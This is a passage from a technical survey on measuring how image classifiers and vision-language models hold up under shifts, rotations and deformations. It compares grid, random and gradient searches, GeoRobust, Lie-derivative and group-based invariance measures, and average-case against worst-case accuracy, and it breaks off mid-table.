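Testing a grid of 775 versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would take almost 39 million runs of the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with two searches that take less computation. Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations per picture and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The gradient search takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss.

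| Accuracy after the search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The networks are the same in every row, so a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher after 200 gradient steps (62.7%) than after a single random transformation (60.9%), because the gradient search gets stuck at the many low local maxima of the loss. On MNIST the loss has fewer local maxima, but it also has large flat regions where the gradient is too small to guide the search.

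A weak search can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was far more accurate than the adversarially trained one under gradient search (62.7% against 33.2%), but less accurate under grid search (2.8% against 6.0%). On MNIST, the ordinary network was slightly less accurate under gradient search (79.8% against 81.2%), but far more accurate under grid search (26.0% against 1.2%).

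What worst-of-k measures depends on k. Let p(x) be the failure fraction of picture x, with a wrong label as the failure. Ten independent draws all miss the failures with probability (1 − p(x))¹⁰, so in general

expected worst-of-k accuracy = average of (1 − p(x))ᵏ over the pictures.

With k = 1, worst-of-k accuracy is the accuracy under a random transformation, and as k grows it approaches the accuracy under the worst one. If 20% of the transformations in the range cause errors on a picture, ten random draws include at least one of them with a probability of 89%. If 1% do, the probability is 9.6%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 draws. Worst-of-10 therefore mainly detects pictures that are misclassified under a large fraction of the range.

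The formula assumes that the search keeps a transformation that produces a wrong label whenever it draws one. Choosing the transformation with the highest loss does not guarantee this. Suppose one transformation gives the correct category a score of 0.40 and the best rival 0.35, while another gives them 0.45 and 0.50. The first has the higher loss because it gives the correct category a lower score, but only the second produces a wrong label. Barbany Mayor (2020), in the student project *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, avoids this problem by preferring transformations that produce wrong labels and using the loss only to break ties.

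Barbany Mayor also tried an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the most harmful transformation found so far. It takes larger steps after a success and smaller ones after a failure. On MNIST, with the same range of shifts and rotations as in the main test, an ordinary network's accuracy was 37.6% after ten steps and 37.9% after a hundred. It was 27.2% with ten independent random draws and 0.0% with the 775-point grid. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most harmful transformations usually lie near the extremes of the range, which a search starting from the original picture seldom reaches.

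The grid accuracy of 0.0% is also far below the 26.0% that Engstrom and colleagues found on the same dataset. Unlike Barbany Mayor's network, theirs averages its responses over all positions before choosing a label. This may explain some of the difference, but training and implementation details differed too.

### How fine the grid must be

A grid search misses errors between the grid points, so grid accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy over the whole range. To estimate how many it misses, Yang and colleagues used a finer grid with ten shifts along each axis and 75 angles, or 7,500 transformations.

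| Training method | CIFAR-10, 775 points | CIFAR-10, 7,500 points | SVHN, 775 points | SVHN, 7,500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 and original pictures | 68.1% | 65.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Worst-of-10 pictures only | 70.4% | 68.3% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Both, with a penalty for changed scores | 75.9% | 74.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% |

Across the datasets, including CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 categories), accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same on every dataset. Yang and colleagues concluded that the coarser grid was good enough for their other experiments.

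This check supports using the grid to compare networks trained on harmful rotations and shifts, the only kind it tested. Ordinary networks might have more of the narrow bands of failure that a coarse grid misses. The check also doesn't cover ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts on the grid are 12 pixels apart. Since even a one-pixel shift can change the predicted label, the grid could miss many errors there.

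In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry found that the number of shifts tested can matter as much as their range. They tested XCiT transformers on two grids of 169 cyclic shifts per picture, one with whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels in each direction and the other with half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Worst shift, up to 6 pixels | Worst shift, up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
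| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Halving the range raised the unmodified networks' accuracy by at most 2 points. Interpolation may be part of the reason, because most shifts on the second grid fall between pixels. The network with adaptive sampling lost no accuracy on the first grid, as its guarantee for whole-pixel cyclic shifts implies. It lost 3 points on the second grid, even though the 169 shifts produced only four different outputs.

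For vision-language models, the closest equivalent is the share of pictures with at least one changed answer, which Rosenfeld and colleagues found to be 19% for GPT-4o. This figure is not comparable with grid accuracy because their test used only shifts and measured changed answers rather than wrong ones.

### GeoRobust

A grid becomes impractical when the test adds scaling or other transformations, because each new parameter multiplies the number of points. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeoRobust, which concentrates its search on the parts of the range likely to contain the worst case and still comes with a guarantee.

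The guarantee relies on a limit to how quickly the network's scores can change. The lead is the correct category's score minus the highest other score, so the label is wrong when the lead is negative. The lead is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if it never changes by more than K per unit of movement. For example, if the lead is 0.5 for the original picture and changes by at most 0.04 per degree, it stays positive up to 12.5 degrees in either direction. If the lead is 0.4 at both +20 and −20 degrees, it is also positive from 10 to 30 degrees on each side. Three runs of the classifier are therefore enough to prove that the label is correct at every angle up to 30 degrees.

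The difficulty is that nobody knows K for a large network, and computing it exactly is infeasible. GeoRobust builds on DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm from 1993 that does not need K:

1. Treat the whole range as one box, with the untransformed picture at its centre, and run the classifier there.
2. Divide the box into thirds along its longest sides and run the classifier at the new centres.
3. Select the boxes that could contain the lowest lead for some possible value of K. A high K favours large boxes, which leave more room for a drop. A low K favours boxes with a low lead at the centre.
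4. Divide the selected boxes in the same way, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Every round divides at least one of the largest boxes, so the search eventually reaches every part of the range. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest lead found is above the true minimum by less than

K (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K now refers to a range rescaled to length 1 in every direction. With four parameters (rotation, two shifts and scaling) and the 150 rounds that they allowed in their main comparison, this comes to 0.29 K. That is a weak guarantee for a network with a large K, and halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds.

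GeoRobust also estimates how low the lead could go, using the steepest slope it has observed in place of K. It calls a picture "verified" if this estimate is above zero. The lead could fall more steeply between the tested points, so this is not a proof. Formal certification, as in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, counts only pictures with a proof that no transformation in the range causes an error, so it gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A search can miss errors, so it gives an upper bound.

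GeoRobust is an efficient search method. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels (10% of the image width) and scaling of up to 10%. The model's accuracy on the untransformed images was 74%.

| Search | Runs per picture | Time per picture | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,000 | 19 s | 49% |
| Grid | 100,000 | 251 s | 46% |
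| GeoRobust | about 1,300 | 4.5 s | 46% |

They then used GeoRobust with the same ranges on 18 ImageNet classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier. These are nine of them:

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the search | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
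| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 million | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 million | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Large BEiT, a vision transformer that first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, did best of the 18 networks. For 23% of the pictures it had labeled correctly, the search still found a transformation that made it mislabel the picture. Swin and ResNet-101 have almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures, but their accuracy under the worst transformations found differs by almost 20 percentage points.

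Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that networks with more parameters are more robust. Across the 18 networks, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy after the search is about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after the search much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.80, although part of this correlation is automatic because a picture that the network already gets wrong also counts as an error after the search.

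They also conclude that making a network deeper helps more than making it wider. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all have about 54% accuracy after the search, so extra depth made no difference here. The wide network did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. Only the "verified" column shows a clear advantage for depth, and its ResNet-50 figure may not be comparable with the others, because GeoRobust ran that network about 800 times per picture and every other network almost 1,300 times or more.

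### Is 30 degrees small?

Grid accuracy has little meaning without its range, because almost any ordinary network will score close to zero if the range is wide enough. Barbany Mayor's MNIST network had 27.2% worst-of-10 accuracy when the range covered shifts and rotations. Adding a shear of up to 20 degrees and separate horizontal and vertical scaling between 0.6 and 1.4 reduced this to 0.16%.

Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits so that the transformed picture would still look similar to the original. A photograph of a dog rotated by 30 degrees is still easy to recognise, and so is a tilted handwritten digit. Misclassifying either one is a real error. But 30 degrees is a large tilt for a photograph of a street or a building, and most training pictures of such scenes are close to upright, so a low grid accuracy may come mostly from views that the network has rarely seen.

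Yang and colleagues propose choosing the range by experiment. Researchers would rotate pictures, measure how long people take to name the object, and keep the angles at which that time stays about the same. This would replace a judgement about what looks similar with a measurement, though the largest acceptable angle would probably differ between objects.

They also point out that a test picture may already be rotated. Suppose photographs of an object naturally vary by up to 15 degrees on either side of upright. Getting from one extreme to the other takes a 30-degree rotation, and since nobody knows a given picture's starting angle, the test has to allow 30 degrees in both directions for every picture. A picture that starts at +15 degrees can then end up at +45, far outside the natural range. The test therefore covers every natural view but also some unnatural ones, so accuracy under the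 worst transformation can be lower than accuracy under the worst natural view.

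## Measuring how far scores and internal features move

A label test ignores how far the scores move, which can mislead in both directions. Take a network with three categories and two pictures of otters, each shifted by one pixel:

| | Otter | Beaver | Seal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Otter |
| Picture A, shifted | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | Otter |
| Picture B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 | Otter |
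| Picture B, shifted | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.23 | Beaver |

A label test counts a failure for picture B but not for picture A, even though picture A's three scores move about 40 times as far (a distance of 0.58 against 0.014). After this move, another small change could make picture A's label wrong. Azulay and Weiss's mean absolute change shows this difference, with a value of 0.42 for picture A and 0.01 for picture B. Other measures use all the scores, or the internal features.

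### Whether a unit keeps firing

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed an early test for single units. A unit is one of the numbers that a network computes internally, and it often responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A good unit should respond to few inputs but keep responding when its pattern moves. The test works as follows:

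1. Set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires" (exceeds the threshold) on 1% of random inputs. This share is the global firing rate G.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Transform these inputs slightly and record the share on which the unit still fires. This is the local firing rate L.
4. Compute the score S = L / G.

A unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs scores 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, and the maximum is about 100. Dividing by G prevents a unit that always fires from getting a high score. For a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues average S over only the best units, such as the top 20%, because a useful network may use some units to represent an object's position, and those units should not be invariant to shifts.

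They used two kinds of input. One was artificial stripes, which they moved or turned. The other was natural video at 60 frames per second, where the transformed input is the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later. Video let them test rotations in three dimensions without having to simulate them. These are the scores for a two-layer network with built-in pooling:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
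|---|---|---|
| Stripes, position | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Stripes, angle | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, 3-D rotation | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Every score is higher in the second layer. This may be partly because each unit there covers a larger area, 31 pixels across instead of 11, so the same movement is a smaller fraction of it. In networks without built-in pooling, extra layers helped only modestly. They lowered invariance to translation slightly and raised invariance to both kinds of rotation.

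*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) criticises this test for assuming that individual units specialise in particular invariances. Two units might have the values 3 and 1 before a shift and 1 and 3 after it. Both values change, but their sum stays at 4, and the next layer can compute that sum. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) measures how much the activations of single units and whole layers vary under transformations.

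### The rate of change as a transformation begins

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output starts to change. Let x_t be the picture x shifted by t, and f(x_t) the list of scores. The Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = d f(x_t)/dt at t = 0.

The local equivariance error (LEE) of a network with K outputs is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² / K over the test pictures. Suppose shifting a picture by 0.1% of its width changes a network's three scores from 0.700, 0.200 and 0.100 to 0.698, 0.2015 and 0.1005. The scores change at rates of −2, 1.5 and 0.5 per picture width, so this picture contributes (4 + 2.25 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 2.17 to the average. Expressing shifts as a fraction of the width makes networks with different input sizes easier to compare.

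A feature map should move with the picture, so measuring its error takes one more step. The test shifts the picture by t, runs the layer, shifts the output back by t and takes the derivative of the result with respect to t. If the layer is equivariant, shifting back restores the original output, so the derivative is zero.

The chain rule then splits the network's error into one contribution per layer:

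L(network) = Σᵢ Jᵢ L(fᵢ)

L(fᵢ) is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ describes how the later layers amplify or shrink it. If an early layer introduces an error of 0.5 and the later layers shrink it to a fifth, that layer contributes 0.1 to the total error. If the last layer then adds 0.3 in the same direction, the total is 0.4, but if it adds 0.3 in the opposite direction, the total is 0.2. Gruver and colleagues report the size of each layer's contribution without its direction, so the reported contributions can add up to more than the network's total error.

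They also derive how much error aliasing causes under a shift. Any row of values is a sum of waves, and H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles across the row. When subsampling turns this wave into one with Alias(n) cycles, the squared error for a shift along the row is

(2π)² Σₙ H_n² (Alias(n) − n)².

Suppose a layer keeps 8 of 16 values. The coarser grid can represent up to 4 cycles, so a wave with 3 cycles survives unchanged and adds no error. A wave with 6 cycles becomes a false wave with −2 cycles, where the minus sign means it runs the other way. This adds (−2 − 6)² = 64 times the wave's squared strength to the error. When the picture moves to the right, the false wave moves three times as far to the left.

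In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues examined, much of the error came from subsampling and from nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the step that turns patches into vectors, and the rest was spread evenly over the nonlinear layers. For ResNet-50, each layer's share was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Convolution is designed for shifts only, so this similarity suggests that all three transformations share a cause. Gruver and colleagues conclude that the main cause is aliasing. Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss the contribution of a ReLU, because shifting values by whole pixels and then applying the ReLU gives the same result as applying the ReLU first.

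They then measured 410 image classifiers. More accurate networks had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among networks of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced the error at least as much as Zhang's blur did. Errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike anything in the training set.

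Part of the link with accuracy may come from confidence, because Gruver and colleagues measure scores after they are scaled to add up to one. With two categories, if the gap between the unscaled scores changes at rate r, a scaled score of p changes at rate p(1−p)r, which is 0.25r at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01r at p = 0.99. A more confident network therefore gets a lower error for the same change in its unscaled scores.

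The finding on transformers also conflicts with a remark by Michaeli and Soudry, who call transformers "even more sensitive to image translations" than convolutional networks. Gruver and colleagues have broader evidence for small shifts, but that evidence does not extend to large combined movements. In Wang and colleagues' search over rotations, shifts and scalings, the transformer Swin lost far more accuracy than ResNet-101, although both started with the same accuracy.

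### Average deviation over a group of rotations

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure large transformations directly. They use a group, a set in which carrying out two transformations in succession always gives another member of the set, and every member has an inverse. Their main example is the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. For a group G and a sample of pictures D, the equivariance deviation of an output that should stay the same is

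E(f, G) = average of m(f(g(x)), f̂(x)) over all x in D and g in G,

where f̂(x) is the average output over all rotated copies of x, and m is a distance. Suppose a feature has the values 2, 4, 6 and 4 under four quarter turns. The average is 4, the distances from it are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and the deviation is 1.

Averaging over a data distribution measures invariance on the kinds of pictures a user expects. Nobody can check a nonlinear network on every possible picture, and failures on pictures that never occur don't matter in use. Averaging also lets researchers compare the same network's invariance on familiar and unfamiliar data. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 pictures per measurement but report that using more did not substantially change the results.

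To test the effect of rotation augmentation, they trained three types of network on satellite pictures of ships, five copies of each with randomly rotated training pictures and five without. They report lower deviation for the networks trained *without* rotated pictures, which would make those networks more invariant. But they also present the result as evidence that the measure works as intended, so they probably swapped the two groups in that sentence. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) found that, as expected, models for microscope images of tissue were more invariant when trained with rotated pictures.

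In a comparison on rotated MNIST digits, the choice of distance m changed which networks appeared more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with layers designed to be equivariant to the eight rotations. All were trained on rotated pictures and exceeded 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks had more invariant features by Euclidean distance, but less invariant ones by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature lists. The cosine measure had been divided by the average similarity between different pictures. Without that division, the equivariant networks' features were more invariant by cosine similarity too. The ordinary networks had apparently learned to push different digits further apart rather than to bring rotated copies of the same digit closer together.

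Invariant scores can be misleading. Untrained networks had much less invariant features than trained networks but far more invariant final scores, probably because an untrained network, much like a constant classifier, gives nearly the same scores to any picture.

The group requirement also limits which transformations the method can test. Rotations between −30 and +30 degrees do not form a group, since two 20-degree turns make a 40-degree turn, which is outside the range. A group that contains a 45-degree turn must also contain a 180-degree turn, which makes a 6 look like a 9. Kvinge and colleagues therefore removed the 9s from their dataset.

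### Deformation compared with noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied smooth deformations, which move neighbouring parts of a picture by slightly different amounts, as if it were printed on rubber. They compare the effect of a random deformation τ with that of random noise η:

R_f = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

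"Typical" means the median over pictures and random draws. The noise changes the pixels as much as the deformations do on average. If the squared change in the output is 0.02 for deformations and 0.4 for noise, R_f is 0.05.

Before training, R_f was close to 1. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for two modern types of network. A fully connected network, which has no built-in treatment of position, ended above 1. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2√R_f, which gives 2% at R_f = 0.01 and 6.3% at R_f = 0.1. The correlation with test error was 0.97, but it was lower on other datasets:

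| Dataset | Correlation, deformation alone | Correlation, R_f |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The "deformation alone" measure compares the effect of a deformation with the difference between two random pictures, rather than with the effect of noise. On SVHN it predicts test error better than R_f does, so the close link between R_f and test error on CIFAR-10 is not a general law.

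R_f is also a doubtful measure of invariance. Petrini and colleagues found that networks became more sensitive to noise as the training set grew, while sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. If the response to noise doubles and the response to deformation stays the same, R_f halves even though the network is no more invariant. The deformations also keep the picture's edges fixed, so they exclude shifts and rotations of the whole picture.

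### Where these measures fail

Distances between features depend on their scale. Kvinge and colleagues point out that multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 would leave every score unchanged but make the measured distances ten times as large. They therefore divide the measured distances by M, the average distance between different pictures, which cancels the effect of rescaling. Shifman and Weiss's check of whether a picture keeps its nearest neighbour also avoids the problem, since rescaling all features does not change which neighbour is nearest.

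A rate at zero says little about a rotation of 10 degrees. Here is the lead of the correct category in two networks as the same picture turns:

| | 0° | 2° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Network B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Network A's lead stays flat for 2 degrees and then falls by 0.06 per degree. Its rate at zero is 0, the best possible value, but network A mislabels the picture at 10 degrees, while network B does not. A zero rate guarantees full invariance only if it holds for every picture, including every rotated copy, and testing only upright photographs does not check this. Gruver and colleagues call the Lie derivative "only a proxy" for invariance to large transformations. They also compared the networks using shifts of up to 10 pixels and found similar trends, which supports the overall pattern for shifts but not the result for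 any single network.

The rate also depends on interpolation. Petrini and colleagues found that the interpolation method affected their results for movements much smaller than a pixel, so they used deformations that move points by about one pixel. Gruver and colleagues use bilinear interpolation and take the limit as the movement approaches zero. With this method, the first bright pixel in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 darkens immediately if the row starts moving right, but stays at 1 if it starts moving left. The rate at zero therefore differs between the two directions.

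Scores that move little on average can still cross a decision boundary. Suppose a shift lowers the correct category's lead by 0.02 on each of 100 pictures in network C. In network D, it lowers the lead by 0.40 on five pictures and leaves the other 95 unchanged, so the average movement is also 0.02. If every lead starts at 0.30, C changes no labels and D changes five. If every lead starts at 0.01, C changes all 100 and D still changes five. Movement therefore predicts label changes only when combined with the starting lead, and GeoRobust tracks the lead.

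### Measurements on foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks, often by using their features directly, so the stability of those features matters even when there are no labels. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated letters and handwritten characters and used cosine similarity to compare the features before and after rotation in CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Similarity was high up to about 30 degrees and then declined, most steeply for DINOv2.

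Feature similarity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed relatively high even at larger angles. But when Qiu and colleagues showed the full model two printed letters and asked whether rotating one could give the other, it answered "yes" for only 2% of the pairs where this was true, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen's failure partly reflects a bias toward answering "no", which it also did for every pair of different letters. High similarity is also weak evidence of rotation invariance by itself, because two different black letters on a white background may have similar features too. Dividing by the similarity between different letters, as Kvinge and colleagues do, would help distinguish invariance from this general similarity.

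The results also depend on which layer is measured. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) compared the layers of several vision transformers. For tasks involving text, all the models had the relevant information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it in the final ones.

*What DINO saw* (2026) avoids the problem of scale by measuring how useful the features remain for a task. It transforms a picture, computes DINOv2's features, reverses the transformation on the feature map and uses the result to outline the objects. The overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 without a transformation, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. A good result for shifts is therefore weak evidence of a good result for rotations, although most photographs are tilted by far less than 90 degrees.

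When a robot's camera picture turns, the movements its model produces should turn with it. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a model that converts camera pictures and instructions into robot movements, on 500 observations and the same eight rotations that Kvinge and colleagues used. The average equivariance error was 7.75, and a redesigned version reduced it to 0.28. These errors don't measure how far a robot arm would miss its target, but their ratio of 27 is informative if both versions express movements on the same scale.

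## How average-case and worst-case measurements diverge

The MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues tested had a random accuracy of 94% and a grid accuracy of 26% on the same pictures and range of transformations. The size of such a gap depends on how the failures are spread across the pictures.

### The failure fraction and the three accuracies

If failure means a wrong label and E stands for the average over all pictures, all three accuracies follow from the failure fraction p(x):

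random accuracy = E[1 − p(x)]

worst-of-k accuracy = E[(1 − p(x))ᵏ]

worst-case accuracy = share of pictures with p(x) = 0.

Random accuracy depends only on the mean of the failure fraction p(x), while the other two also depend on how the failures are distributed across pictures. Suppose two pictures have a mean failure fraction of 0.1. If both have p = 0.1, each has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws. If one has p = 0 and the other p = 0.2, the chances are 100% and 11%, which average 55%. For a given mean, worst-of-k accuracy is higher when the failure fractions are more unequal.

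For a random accuracy a, worst-of-k accuracy therefore lies between aᵏ and a. It equals aᵏ if every picture has the same failure fraction, and a if every picture fails always or never. With k = 2 the formula becomes

E[(1 − p(x))²] = a² + variance of p(x),

so two draws per picture are enough to measure how unequal the failure fractions are. If random accuracy is 90% and both draws succeed on 85% of the pictures, the variance is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04.

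Here are three imaginary networks tested on 100 pictures. All have a random accuracy of 90%.

| Network | Where the failures are | Random accuracy | Worst-of-10 accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 10 pictures fail under every transformation | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixed | 20 pictures fail under half of them | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Spread | 100 pictures fail under a tenth of them | 90% | 35% | 0% |

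For the mixed network, ten draws find almost as many failures as a complete search, because they miss a picture with p = 0.5 only once in 1,024 tries. But for the spread network, they miss more than a third of the failing pictures. The concentrated network may mislabel its ten pictures even in their original position, in which case its errors have nothing to do with geometric invariance.

Random accuracy sets an upper limit on worst-case accuracy but almost no lower limit. A network that misclassifies every picture at just one point of a 775-point grid has an average accuracy of 99.9% over the grid and a grid accuracy of 0%.

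### How concentrated the failures are in real networks

The standard ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues had a random accuracy of 63.4%. If every picture had the same failure fraction, the worst of ten would leave 0.634¹⁰, or about 1%, but the measured figure was 47.8%. The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| Dataset | Random accuracy | Worst-of-10 if all p(x) were equal | Worst-of-10, measured | Grid accuracy |
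|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 55% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The measured figure on every dataset is far above the figure expected if all pictures failed equally often, so some pictures fail much more often than others. Choosing among the ten draws by their loss may raise the measured figures a little, but it is very unlikely to raise one from 1% to 47.8%.

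The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks also have similar average-case accuracies but very different worst-case accuracies. Their random accuracies differ by 2.5 points and their grid accuracies by almost 29.

A simple model gives an idea of what the distributions look like. Suppose that some pictures never fail, some always fail, and the rest all have the same small failure fraction. Only one set of values then reproduces the three measured accuracies for each dataset:

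| Dataset | Never fail | Fail occasionally | Always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26% | 71%, each under 4% of transformations | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 67%, each under 13% | 31% |
| ImageNet | 31% | 34%, each under 7% | 34% |

The real distributions are surely smoother. The CIFAR-10 network mislabels only 7% of the untransformed pictures, so most of the 31% that "always fail" must actually fail under many transformations, but not all. Still, the model shows why grid accuracy on MNIST is so low although random errors are rare. The network mislabels most digits under a few combinations of shift and angle, and one such combination is enough for a digit to count as an error in the grid measurement.

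Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points at which each image failed, which shows the concentration directly. On MNIST, about 10% of the digits that the network labeled correctly when untransformed were mislabeled at 20% or more of the points. Those digits account for at least 2 of the 5.8 percentage points of accuracy that the network loses under random transformations.

### Both measures on the same shifts

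Shifman and Weiss used the same crop shifts of 1,000 ImageNet pictures to measure the average and the worst case. They counted changes in the predicted label rather than wrong labels. "Worst shift" is the share of pictures whose predicted label stays the same under every shift in the range.

| Network | Consistency, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Consistency, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
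|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 87.7% |

ConvNeXt is a newer family of convolutional networks, represented here by a small and a large version. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

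Dividing the average failure rate by the share of pictures that fail at least once gives the average failure rate among those pictures. For DINOv2 and shifts of up to one pixel, this is 2.4 / 6.5, or about 37%, so these pictures change label under about three of the eight possible shifts on average. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the rate falls to 26%, because the group then also includes pictures that fail only occasionally.

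Widening the range of shifts lowered DINOv2's average consistency by less than 2 points but its worst-shift figure by more than 9. A wider range contains all the shifts of the narrower one, so it can only add vulnerable pictures. The average can rise or fall, depending on whether the added shifts are easier or harder than the old ones.

The gap is wider for features. In the nearest-neighbour test, DINOv2 matched a picture to the same most similar image after 84.8% of random one-pixel shifts, but only 62.4% of pictures kept the same match under all of them. At nine pixels the figures were 74.8% and 26.9%. A DINOv2 search for similar pictures would therefore return a different first result for roughly one in four copies shifted by nine pixels, and at least one such shift would change the first result for almost three pictures in four.

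#### Choosing the crop after the shift

Shifman and Weiss also propose a method that improves both figures without retraining. Their program scores every possible 140-pixel crop of a 224-pixel picture with a fixed formula and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the picture shifts by a pixel, nearly all the same crops are still there in a new position, so the program usually selects the same one. The formula does not need to recognise objects, so even a random filter works, provided it always gives the same crop the same score.

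The method has a guaranteed lower limit for each measurement. Let m be the number of crop positions in each direction (85 in this case) and D the largest shift. If the highest score is equally likely to be at any position, then

consistency ≥ ((m − D) / (m + D))²

share of pictures that survive every shift ≥ ((m − 2D) / (m + 2D))².

The worst-case limit has 2D where the average-case limit has D because the selected crop must stay inside the picture for shifts in both directions, whereas a single random shift goes in only one. For one pixel, the average-case limit is 95.4% and the worst-case limit is 91.0%. For nine pixels, they are 65.4% and 42.3%, so the worst-case guarantee weakens much faster.

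With the random filter, the share of pictures on which DINOv2's label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.7%. For nearest neighbours it rose from 62.4% to 94.7%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. It fell by about 5 points for both versions of ConvNeXt, although Shifman and Weiss describe the loss as modest. The larger drop suggests that the loss depends on how well a network handles smaller crops.

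#### The number of attempts

Wani and colleagues report both measurements for several kinds of change to the picture. The number of transformed copies per picture differs between the kinds, and this affects only the worst-case figure. For Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions:

| Transformation | Copies per picture | Copies with a changed answer | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
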